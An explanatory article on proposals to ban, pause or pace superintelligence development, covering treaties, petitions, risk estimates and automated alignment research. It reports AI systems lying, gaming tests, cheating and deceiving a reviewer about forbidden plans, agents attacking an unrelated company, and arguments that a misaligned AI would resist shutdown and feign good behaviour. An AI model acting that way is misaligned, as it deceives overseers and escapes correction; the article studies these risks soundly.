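# Prohibiting or slowing the development of superintelligence

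## What is superintelligence, and what would it mean to prohibit or slow it?

Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), is AI that substantially outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, from scientific research to strategy and the design of further AI systems. Several leading AI companies say they aim to build it. Many scientists, campaigners and legislators believe that nobody knows how to control such a system. They want governments to prohibit its development until somebody does, or at least to slow the work leading to it. Opponents think a ban would be unworkable or that delay would do more harm than good. Most of the proposals focus on the development of very large AI models.

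### How developers make and run a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. It consists mainly of numbers called weights, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, puts the number of weights at hundreds of billions to trillions. Developers set the weights through training rather than by hand. In the first stage, pre-training, the developer starts with arbitrary weights, has the model predict what comes next in vast amounts of text and other data, and after each batch adjusts the weights in the direction that would have reduced the error. Training usually continues with reinforcement learning, in which the model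 attempts tasks, such as writing a program that must pass certain tests, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour whatever earned a good score. Researchers can sometimes link a feature of the weights to particular inputs or outputs, but they cannot read from the weights why a model made a given choice, or give it a goal by editing them.

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, but the finished model is a file that people can copy and run on far less hardware. Running it to answer questions or carry out work is called inference. Scher and colleagues therefore want to stop a dangerous model before anyone has trained it. Once it exists, governments would also have to police its use, which would require much more intrusive controls.

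The usual measure of a training run is its total FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation by a computer. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or four million billion billion. Policy writers count computing power in H100-equivalents, named after Nvidia's H100 AI chip; sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. As algorithms and data improve, developers need less computation to reach the same capability. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the amount needed falls by about a factor of three each year. A fixed limit on FLOP therefore restricts capabilities less over time.

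### Alignment and recursive self-improvement

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, even where they cannot check that it does. Nobody can set a model's aims directly, so developers reward good behaviour in training and hope that it carries over to new situations, but sometimes it doesn't. Scher and colleagues point to models that exploit loopholes in their tests or lie to their users, despite the best efforts of the companies that made them. In a more serious case in the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (models that act on a computer over many steps) attacked the company Hugging Face, although nobody had asked them to and the company was unrelated to their task.

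Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the next round of research. People use the term for very different degrees of AI involvement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the head of the AI company Anthropic, applies it to AI's growing share in building the next generation of models, and he says that in this sense it has begun across the industry. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* uses a narrower meaning, a system that designs and develops its own successor without human intervention. Scher and colleagues think that AI systems doing the research themselves might produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years, so their draft restricts some research as well as large training runs.

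### AGI, early transformative AI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs at about human level across cognitive tasks. Early transformative AI means the first systems that can change the economy, warfare or AI research on a large scale while still well short of superintelligence. Because this second term is defined by effects rather than test scores, a model with many weaknesses could qualify through its skill at writing software alone.

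What counts as superintelligence is disputed partly because of small but important differences in wording. The *Statement on Superintelligence* from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, describes systems that outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks. The statement's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026; now dated March 2026 on the institute's website), uses "most" instead. A system that outperformed every living person on two thirds of cognitive tasks and failed at the rest would be superintelligent under the press release's definition but not under the statement's.

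Definitions of AGI also vary. Scher and colleagues require human-level performance across all cognitive domains. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, from the newsletter One Useful Thing, requires only that an AI be as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do with a computer, which excludes physical work and most actual jobs. Musser observes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the term's meaning has shifted since it spread beyond the technical literature.

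AI capabilities improve unevenly, so better wording would not settle what counts as superintelligence. A model can be far ahead of any human in one field and behind a teenager in another, and there may never be a point at which everyone agrees that it has become superintelligent. This is a problem for a law, and the bills and draft treaties define superintelligence in different ways. Scher and colleagues avoid the problem by setting their limit well below superintelligence. They want to halt progress before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research.

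### Four kinds of proposal

A *prohibition* is a legal ban on developing superintelligence, either permanent or in force until stated conditions are met. The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a conditional ban. A *moratorium*, or pause, stops a class of AI development for a time. The best-known proposal for one is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that called for a pause on training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. A *compute cap* limits the number of computing operations (FLOP) that anyone may use to train a model, or the computing power that an actor may hold.

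*Pacing* slows frontier development without stopping it, through waiting periods, tests or agreed limits. Amodei's version includes a waiting period before a much more capable new model may help improve its successor. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), he wants this period to last about 60 to 90 days, with an agency able to extend it, so that human researchers have time to study the new model. Anthropic is testing a 14-day version on itself and has postponed pre-training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027.

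| Kind | What it restricts | For how long | What would lift it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition (Future of Life Institute, 2025 statement) | Development of superintelligence | No fixed term | Broad scientific consensus that developers will proceed safely and controllably, and strong public support |
| Moratorium (Future of Life Institute, 2023 letter) | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | No formal test; the time was for writing safety protocols that outside experts would audit |
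| Compute cap (Scher and colleagues) | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP; runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring | As long as the danger lasts, possibly decades | Perhaps a years-long record of solved alignment problems, agreement that the methods work, controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project |
| Pacing (Mynavi News, on Amodei's plan) | Use of a much more capable new model to improve the next one | About 60 to 90 days for each such model | The end of the wait, unless an agency extends it |

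These kinds of restriction overlap. Scher and colleagues propose their cap on training compute as a way to enforce a prohibition, and it would restrict development immediately. DeepSeek-R1 and other models that existed in 2025 took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so nobody could lawfully train another model of that size.

The proposals differ more sharply in what happens if nobody acts. Development resumes when a waiting period runs out, whereas a conditional prohibition stays in force until its conditions are met, so the burden of proof falls on those who want to build superintelligence. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the 2025 statement, relied on this distinction when he said in Hardin's press release that the statement was not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. That describes the logic fairly, but if the safety measures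 never arrive, the effect is the same as a permanent ban.

Supporters of prohibition and supporters of pacing reject each other's approach. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti argues for the campaign group ControlAI that slowing the development of superintelligence would do nothing about the threat of extinction, because superintelligence would still arrive. He would allow other AI development, including for defence, to continue. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build the technology first, the benefits are large, and he believes it can be built safely. His waiting period of 60 to 90 days between generations would allow at most four to six generations a year, however fast training became, but it would not limit how capable they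 could be. Even this proposal divides the industry. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported his call for a slowdown, while Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia and President Trump disagreed with it.

### From the pause letter to superintelligence

A Future of Life Institute letter dated 22 March 2023, about a week after GPT-4's release, called on all AI labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute counted 31,810 signatories. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not agree quickly. Fortune (2023) pointed out that they did not explain how the pause would be verified. The signatories did not mean to stop AI development in general. Labs and independent experts would use the time to develop shared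 safety protocols, while policymakers set up new regulators, a way of tracking large pools of computing power, and rules on liability. The letter cites human cloning and human germline modification as precedents because society has held back on both.

No such pause followed. About a week later, a former Google employee wrote in The Conversation that the industry "shows no sign of slowing down", and said a Microsoft executive had reportedly described very high pressure from the top to release GPT-4 and other new models to the public quickly. The labs went on to train much stronger systems, and no government intervened.

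As of 2026, Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 made little sense. He says the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people effectively, so alignment researchers could learn little from them, whereas he calls today's models a gold mine. This argument has some force for alignment research but less for the letter's other proposals, since legislators could have set up a regulator or an audit system even while models were weak. Amodei also runs a company that a pause would have held back.

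Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned about the dangers of advanced AI for years, made the opposite complaint in TIME within days of the letter. He granted that a six-month pause would be better than nothing but refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. He was concerned with what happens after AI becomes smarter than humans, rather than with what the letter called "human-competitive" intelligence. The letter's limit also became outdated, because it was tied to GPT-4, the leading model at the time, which ordinary commercial products have long since surpassed.

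In 2025 campaigners began calling for a ban on superintelligence itself, most visibly in the Future of Life Institute's statement of 22 October, which Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) covered that day. One reason is that AI companies had openly named superintelligence as their goal. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* cites OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, who describes his firm as a superintelligence research company first and foremost. Such a ban would also leave existing products alone, so people who use and like current AI can support it. But it is harder to define than a limit on computing power, because an inspector can, at least in principle, find out how many FLOP went into a model but has no way to measure how far a developer still is from superintelligence.

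### Capability in late 2026

Frontier systems now match or beat specialists at much of the work that people do on computers. The most striking example is a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, which Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found with the company's model Claude and released on 20 November 2026. He wrote that near the finish Claude "far outpaced me" (quoted in Mint, *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof with software that checks each logical step (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The proof is far too long for any human to check, so this is the best confirmation available for now (Hindustan Times, *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*). In AI research, Anthropic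 claims that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's work, a self-reported figure from September (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026). The independent evaluator METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic and concluded in November that its models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, mostly because of AI assistance, and that human researchers were still in control. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so outsiders must take more than usual on trust (Diario Popular, *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, 2026). Whether any of this counts as AGI is contested. Huang and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said in September that AGI had arrived, or as good as arrived, with the model GPT-6 Astra, but AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither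 man gave a definition or a test. One Useful Thing's verdict on Claude Fable 5.2, a model from November, is "almost". Elon Musk greeted the Riemann proof as the arrival of superintelligence, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that AI still cannot manage fully autonomous driving, which most 17-year-olds learn in 20 hours of practice (NDTV, *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'*, 2026).

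## Why would danger concentrated in superintelligence call for a halt?

The case for a halt is mainly about systems that do not exist yet. Its best-known version is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book from September 2025 by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, they hold that the default outcome of building superhuman AI is that humans lose control of it, with consequences severe enough to threaten humanity's survival. In The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, Kelsey Piper writes that the only question that matters about such a book is whether its central claim is correct. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, who also work at MIRI, starts from the same claim. The argument runs roughly like this:

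1. People could recover from the disasters that weaker AI systems might cause, but not from losing control of a superintelligence.
2. Developers align AI by trial and error, which fails if the first serious error is fatal.
3. One developer anywhere is enough to endanger everyone.
4. Nobody can say in advance at what scale of training the danger begins.

If all this is true, development should stop everywhere, well short of superintelligence, until someone has solved alignment.

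### Why there might be no second try

Scher and colleagues think weaker systems could wreck economies through rapid automation, set off wars, help terrorists make biological weapons or keep police states in power. These catastrophes might be unprecedented, but humanity would probably survive them. A superintelligence could take away people's power to repair the damage.

*The Problem*, MIRI's statement of its own case, argues that a capable enough AI system with the wrong goals would resist correction and compete with people for what they need to live. To complete long and complicated projects, a system has to keep steering towards an outcome despite obstacles, as the chess program Stockfish does on the board. This does not require feelings or human-like desires. Almost any outcome is easier to reach with more resources, and harder to reach after someone has switched the system off or changed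 its goals. As a minimum picture of a superintelligence's abilities, MIRI suggests a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than humans, completing about two hundred years of thought in a week.

MIRI concedes that experiments and construction would not speed up by the same factor, though it expects a superintelligence to find ways around most delays. But Jakub Kraus, who reviewed the book for Lawfare, calls its thesis unproven and thinks it leaves open, among other questions, whether misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. The case for a halt does not depend on the more dramatic parts of the story, however, because a loss of control could be permanent even if nobody died.

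Another of Kraus's open questions is how hard alignment is. The book's online *Resources for Chapter 10* define the task modestly, as getting useful work from a superintelligence reliably and without a catastrophe. MIRI doubts that current training can achieve even this, and draws an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who reproduced, but it instilled only rough substitutes for the aim of reproducing, such as a taste for sugar and fat, which stopped serving that purpose once people invented junk food. Training may likewise instil substitutes that diverge from the intended goals as the system grows more capable. Some researchers think animal breeding is a better comparison, because developers choose what to reward and can check the results as they go. Humans bred for friendliness over many generations might well have turned out friendly. Neither analogy is strong evidence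 about AI training, because neural networks are not animals.

The case for a halt depends most on the claim that developers cannot make superintelligence safe by trial and error. Developers make today's models behave by finding failures, retraining and testing again. MIRI argues that many of the problems with superintelligence will not appear in weaker systems, so developers must solve them on the "first critical try". Testing a system that cannot seize power does not show how it would behave if it could. MIRI compares this to testing whether a candidate would abuse high office by giving them power in a board game while they know you are watching. A good theory of how behaviour in training relates to behaviour afterwards would help, but developers could not fully test it until failure would be fatal.

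Lessons from situations where mistakes are survivable may still hold in situations where mistakes kill you. A commenter under the LessWrong post *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* accepts that these situations differ but asks for a reason to think they differ in ways that matter, pointing out that a machine from America usually works in Australia.

Other researchers expect developers to learn alignment gradually, on successive models. On this view, nobody has to align a system vastly more capable than the ones they already understand. Each generation of AI helps to align a slightly better successor, so the overseers improve as the systems become harder to oversee. Doubters reply that small risks add up. Suppose, for illustration, that alignment has a 98% chance of surviving each handover. It would then survive twenty handovers only about two times in three. This process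 also needs an aligned system to start from, and the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 suggests that at least one leading developer did not have one. However, everyone survived that serious failure and investigators could study it, as the gradual view would predict.

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) attack the book's evidence. They regard the book as the nearest thing to a canonical case for AI doom, and say a reader would expect a book with its title to be full of evidence. One of its three parts is a science-fiction story about how disaster might happen, although Scott Alexander's *Book Review* notes that the story comes with caveats and serves only as an example. Barnett and colleagues have a stake in the matter, since they say critics accuse their own work of helping to destroy the world. Still, their charge of unfalsifiability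 has some force against the idea of a single critical try. If a misaligned system would behave well until it was sure of winning, good behaviour in today's models is no evidence against the theory, even though bad behaviour would support it. This makes the theory hard to test, but not false. Optimists have a similar problem, because they cannot point to a superintelligence that turned out well.

### One builder anywhere, at an unknown scale

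If nobody can align a superintelligence, it hardly matters whether a company, an army, a democracy or a dictatorship builds it. MIRI likens the technology to a suicide bomb that kills its maker along with everyone else, and MIRI's *Summary* of the draft treaty says that creating it anywhere would threaten every state's national security. Supporters of a halt therefore want it to be worldwide. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together but did not enforce the pause elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years.

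This step depends on the claim about alignment. Suppose a careful developer had an even chance of aligning a superintelligence and a reckless one had almost none. It would then matter a great deal who built it first, and a careful developer who stopped alone might make things worse. Amodei's worry about authoritarian states makes sense only if the careful developer has a decent chance of success. The same worry can keep people racing even when they fear the outcome. Scher and colleagues report that Elon Musk has indicated he takes part because others would build superintelligence without him.

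Scher and colleagues say the field has no reliable way to predict when systems will acquire dangerous capabilities, so they would set a low limit on scale to avoid overshooting. MIRI thinks systems could acquire these capabilities abruptly. In the board game Go, AI went within a year from never beating even the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. But Go is unusually favourable to rapid progress, because a program can play itself endlessly and gets a clear result every time.

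MIRI cites an estimate that by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the limit in its draft treaty. None of them overpowered anyone, so with the methods of that time the danger evidently began at a larger amount of compute. Nobody knows how much larger, and better algorithms keep lowering that amount. This uncertainty is a reason to stop early, but it also means that a halt may come much earlier than necessary and prevent the development of systems that would have been safe.

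### The 10% argument

MIRI's research leadership puts the probability of human extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments respond aggressively and soon. Someone who finds this figure far too high might still support a halt. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, because in fields such as the nuclear industry, society takes strict precautions against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

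They write that many experts put the chance of extinction from future AI at around 10%. In a 2023 survey of researchers at top AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at all tasks. Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio gave a 20% probability of catastrophe that year. Amodei has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation at 10 to 25%. MIRI also quotes Geoffrey Hinton, another of the field's most cited scientists, who once suggested 10% within 20 years as a reasonable figure for governments and in April 2024 said he actually thought the risk was more than 50%. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's team for aligning superintelligence, put the chance of an extinction-level catastrophe between 10% and 90%.

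Some of these numbers estimate the chance of extinction, while others include any disaster on a similar scale. Some assume that AI surpasses humans, and others cover only the period up to a given date. Most respondents in the survey gave figures below 10%. All the figures are personal judgements, and there are no past cases to check them against. Even so, they would have to be hundreds of times too high for the danger to fall to the level at which society already takes strict precautions, based on Scher and colleagues' comparison.

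It is easier to show that a risk is unacceptable than to show that it calls for a halt. Most governments with nuclear power regulate reactors instead of forbidding them, and Scher and colleagues themselves grant that bans are not usually the best way to deal with a dangerous technology. A halt is justified only if it would remove much of the risk and no less drastic measure would do as well. Amodei's estimate of the risk is in the range that Scher and colleagues call unacceptable, yet he opposes a halt. He and MIRI disagree at least as much about the remedy as about the size of the risk.

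### Could AI do the alignment research?

The most serious alternative to a long halt is to solve alignment by having early transformative AI do years of research in a short time, before anyone builds a superintelligence. OpenAI set up a team for this in July 2023 and disbanded it ten months later, and Anthropic is pursuing the idea now. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith recommends starting with research that people can check through experiments or formal proofs. AI could do much of that work, and the results would help developers automate the rest safely.

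Experimental evidence was available by August 2026 in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and UC Berkeley. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models, including deception, caving in to a user's mistaken beliefs and complying with disguised harmful requests. Five agents at a time worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single chip and received a score for how much of the gap between the model's original behaviour and perfect behaviour the method had closed. The rules excluded methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities or copied a stronger model's behaviour.

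On all ten problems, the top method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 human researchers, who had up to eight hours each and covered seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unfair, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so was partly due to luck. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no difference.

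Another experiment came closer to the actual plan, in which a weaker system aligns a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. About 2,400 examples raised the early version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. This is impressive for so little data, but the early version had already had some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was working directly towards the audit that produced the score. The two models were also close in ability, whereas a superintelligence might be far more capable than its overseers.

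Chen and colleagues also caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In most of these cases an agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight an agent tried to deceive the reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of the successes they report came from cheating. But the reviewer was itself an instance of Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have shared some of the agents' blind spots, and they note that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

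Chen and colleagues restrict their claims to failures that existing tests can measure. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that the decisive work is judging whether the next system is safe, which no benchmark can settle. Nobody can release a dangerous system to see what it does, so researchers have to rely on indirect evidence and decide how much it proves. The paper argues that this problem would remain even if the AIs doing the research were not plotting against anyone.

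Combining the signs is difficult too. Suppose five tests would each miss a scheming model one time in five. If the tests were independent, all five would miss it only once in 3,125 cases, but if they all had the same blind spot, they would miss it once in five. AI researchers with the same weights and training data are likely to share blind spots. Bowkis and colleagues add that training on human approval removes only the mistakes reviewers notice. They cite a test with impossible programming tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time by default. In most sciences later work exposes such errors, but here the correction might come only after someone had deployed a misaligned system. Bowkis and colleagues do not claim that the plan must fail, and they see possible ways forward, such as breaking a judgement that people cannot check into parts that they can.

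MIRI's objection is more basic. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI of merely human ability could not align a superintelligence, and that nobody could trust an AI clever enough to do so without first solving alignment. Scher and colleagues are less absolute. They say automated alignment research might work with a detailed plan and far more caution than the field shows today, but they call relying on it "an irresponsible gamble". Early systems may be unable to solve the problem quickly, and more capable ones are more dangerous. The approach also requires either that early systems are aligned or that people can get useful work out of misaligned ones, and Scher and colleagues consider both unlikely.

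The experiments by Chen and colleagues have weakened the part of this objection about ability, at least for failures that tests can measure, and thousands of systems working together need not each surpass every human genius. The part about trust has held up better. Software can check a mathematical proof step by step, but nothing comparable can check the claim that a new AI system is safe. Extra labour may not be enough either. *Why I don’t believe Superalignment will work* compares the plan to shovelling sand, which goes faster with more workers, and warns that there may be bedrock underneath. It also predicts that most labs would not use the time for safety. A halt just before superintelligence could force them to wait while the alignment research went on, so the same plan can include both automated research and a halt.

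### Where the risk must lie: an illustrative example

How much a halt at that point would achieve depends on when the danger comes. Suppose the world faces a risk p of catastrophe from early transformative AI and, if it gets through that, a risk q from superintelligence. The total risk is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q). Suppose also that a halt between the two stages gives researchers time and cuts q to a quarter of its original value. This figure and those below are illustrative.

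| Illustrative case | Risk at early transformative AI | Risk at superintelligence | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger mostly at superintelligence, no halt | 5% | 40% | 43% |
| The same with a halt between the stages | 5% | 10% | 14.5% |
| Danger mostly at early transformative AI, no halt | 30% | 10% | 37% |
| The same with a halt between the stages | 30% | 2.5% | about 32% |

The same fourfold cut lowers the total by 28.5 percentage points when most of the danger comes from superintelligence, but by only about 5 when most of it comes from early transformative AI. A halt between the stages can't undo earlier harm, so the total can never fall below the early risk. Such a halt can be the main remedy only if most of the total risk comes after it, meaning that (1 − p)q is larger than p. With an early risk of 5% and a later risk of 40%, superintelligence accounts for 38 of the 43 points.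 With 30% and 10%, it accounts for 7 of 37, and halving the early risk would bring the total down to 23.5%, a much larger reduction than the halt would achieve.

A halt achieves less if somebody builds superintelligence in secret while it lasts. In the case with 5% and 40%, a one-in-three chance of this, at the original risk of 40%, raises the total from 14.5% to 24%. If the secret builder is more reckless and the risk is 60%, the total rises to about 30%. With a builder that reckless, the halt does more harm than good once the chance of secret building exceeds 60%. The claim that one builder anywhere is enough therefore makes a halt both more urgent and more fragile. A long halt also gives early transformative AI more time to do damage, which the table leaves out.

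A halt before early transformative AI could reduce both risks. If it cut risks of 30% and 10% to a quarter of their size, the total would drop from 37% to about 10%. But researchers would lack the most useful systems to study and much of the help that automated research might give. If the earlier halt cut a 5% risk to 1.25% but a 40% risk only to 20%, the total would be 21%, higher than the 14.5% from stopping later. Scher and colleagues choose the earlier halt, before any system can automate AI research. That choice makes sense if one shares their doubt that such a system could be trusted with alignment work, but much less sense if one expects it to do most of that work.

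## What did the public statements of 2025 ask for, and who signed them?

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, a one-sentence petition published by the Future of Life Institute on 22 October 2025, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The prohibition would remain until scientists broadly agree that developers will proceed "safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in". In a note above the petition, the institute grants that AI tools may bring unprecedented health and prosperity, then lists people's fears about superintelligence, including economic obsolescence, the loss of civil liberties, and extinction. The petition's stated purpose is to create "common knowledge", so that people who oppose a rush to superintelligence can see how many others do too.

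### What the sentence leaves open

Both conditions have to hold, so the ban could stay in place if the public did not want superintelligence, even after scientists had agreed that it was safe. Scientists would also have to agree before anyone had built such a system. The statement names no body to judge whether scientists agree, and sets no level of agreement that would count. It does not specify whether the public means that of one country or of the whole world. It also sets no threshold at which an AI project counts as developing superintelligence, and includes no means of enforcement.

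It is also unclear how early the halt would begin. Scher and colleagues would halt development before AI can automate AI research, whereas a ban on superintelligence alone might let developers go well past that point. One signatory, commenting under the essay *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence*, wanted the ban to cover AGI too, arguing that adding hardware alone would make a true AGI superhuman.

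The signatories want different things. In Hardin's press release, Yoshua Bengio hopes to find a way to "safely advance toward superintelligence", while the actor Stephen Fry calls it "a frontier too far" and the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore considers it immoral and completely unnecessary. Stuart Russell said the proposal was not a ban in the usual sense, which fits Bengio's position much better than Moore's.

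### The signatories

Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and five Nobel laureates signed this statement. Scientists had signed such statements before, but the political range of the signatories was more unusual. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck joined Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. Other signatories included Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who had chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the papal AI adviser Paolo Benanti, and Prince Harry and Meghan. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, later said that Mullen signed because he saw a loss of control as a threat to national security, Bannon because he feared that American workers would come to depend on handouts, and religious leaders because they were concerned about human dignity.

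The launch release names a few dozen signatories and mentions hundreds of others. The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction* reported more than 2,000 signatures around launch day, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported over 50,000 that autumn. By late July 2026 the Future of Life Institute counted 71,390, including 5,000 from the campaign group Ekō, which ran the same petition. Most people therefore signed in the first weeks. The total is more than double that of the 2023 pause letter, but a petition doesn't measure what share of the public agrees with it.

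The launch release did not list the heads of the leading AI companies among the signatories. In 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" but proposed no particular measure. Elon Musk had signed the pause letter. A chief executive can easily agree that extinction deserves attention, but the 2025 statement called for a ban on what several of these companies are trying to build.

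### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

Senior people from the same companies did sign the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched at the United Nations on 22 September 2025. Its signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Ian Goodfellow of Google DeepMind and Anthropic's security chief Jason Clinton. It also has more Chinese support, including from the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, the company Z.ai and two AI institutes in Beijing. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed it.

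The Global Call for AI Red Lines urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that no AI developer or user may cross, with robust enforcement. The organisers envisage a treaty, national regulators that license advanced systems, and an inspection body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The call is much more specific about deadlines and enforcement than the superintelligence statement, but less specific about what to forbid, because the organisers endorse no particular red line and leave the choice to scientists and diplomats. Their examples include AI control of nuclear launches and systems that people cannot immediately shut down.

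The list of examples does not include superintelligence itself. One example would forbid systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation, which would restrict recursive self-improvement. But a company could comply by authorising each round of self-improvement and still build a superintelligence. Employees of AI companies could therefore support the call without opposing their employers' main goal.

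The deadline was also less firm than it sounds, because the organisers' own timetable had 2026 ending with either a UN resolution inviting negotiations or a group of willing states opening talks on a treaty. By mid-2026 they could point to six workshops in five countries and contacts with diplomats from more than twenty, but no agreement.

### Too vague, or too powerful?

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, criticized the superintelligence statement soon after it appeared. He later debated it with Tegmark on the podcast Doom Debates, and Liron Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball* includes a transcript. Ball expects that a ban using any legal definition of superintelligence would forbid things people want. His example is a system that has largely solved mathematics, speeds up science, and beats everyone at coding and legal reasoning. He thought such a system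 would probably exist by about 2030 without threatening to take over the world. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents makes it harder to be confident that such a system would be harmless.

Ball also worried about how the ban would ever end. He argued that researchers have to build at least large parts of a superintelligence under controlled conditions to find out whether it is safe. If the law allows only an approved group to do that, the group has a monopoly and may become a "global governmental cartel". His worst fear is tyranny, in which a few people control the technology and most others have little power over their own lives. According to *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence*, he claimed that he would have kept quiet if the signatories had wanted never to build superintelligence.

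Tegmark replied that the vagueness was "not a bug, but a feature". People could agree that child labour should be illegal before anyone had defined "child" or "labour", and that agreement gave lawmakers a reason to work out the details. The blogger Scott Alexander defended the statement on similar grounds, and asked why even the version of the ban Ball feared would be worse than doing nothing. Ball answered, correctly, that child labour is far easier to regulate, but this is an objection to the eventual law rather than to a public declaration that one is needed.

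In the debate, however, Tegmark described something that sounds less like a ban. He wanted a regulator similar to the US Food and Drug Administration, which makes companies show that a drug is safe enough before they sell it. An AI company would have to show, for example, that its system would not help terrorists make biological weapons or overthrow the government. The law would not need to define superintelligence. Ball pointed out that this is a licensing regime. He doubted that a company could prove its system would not do such things, and he expected established interests to use the regulator to block useful systems that threatened jobs.

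Tegmark's proposal avoids the problem of definition, but his comparison with drugs doesn't quite fit the statement. A drug company may develop a drug and test it on volunteers, under supervision, before the regulator decides whether it can be sold. The statement would forbid development itself, and many of its supporters fear that even testing a superintelligence could be fatal. Tegmark also mentioned laboratories that need special facilities and prior approval to work on dangerous viruses, which is a closer match. This comparison answers part of Ball's worry about a cartel, since many separate laboratories can hold such approvals. But some people would still be allowed to do what the law forbids everyone else to do, and the statement doesn't specify who they should be.

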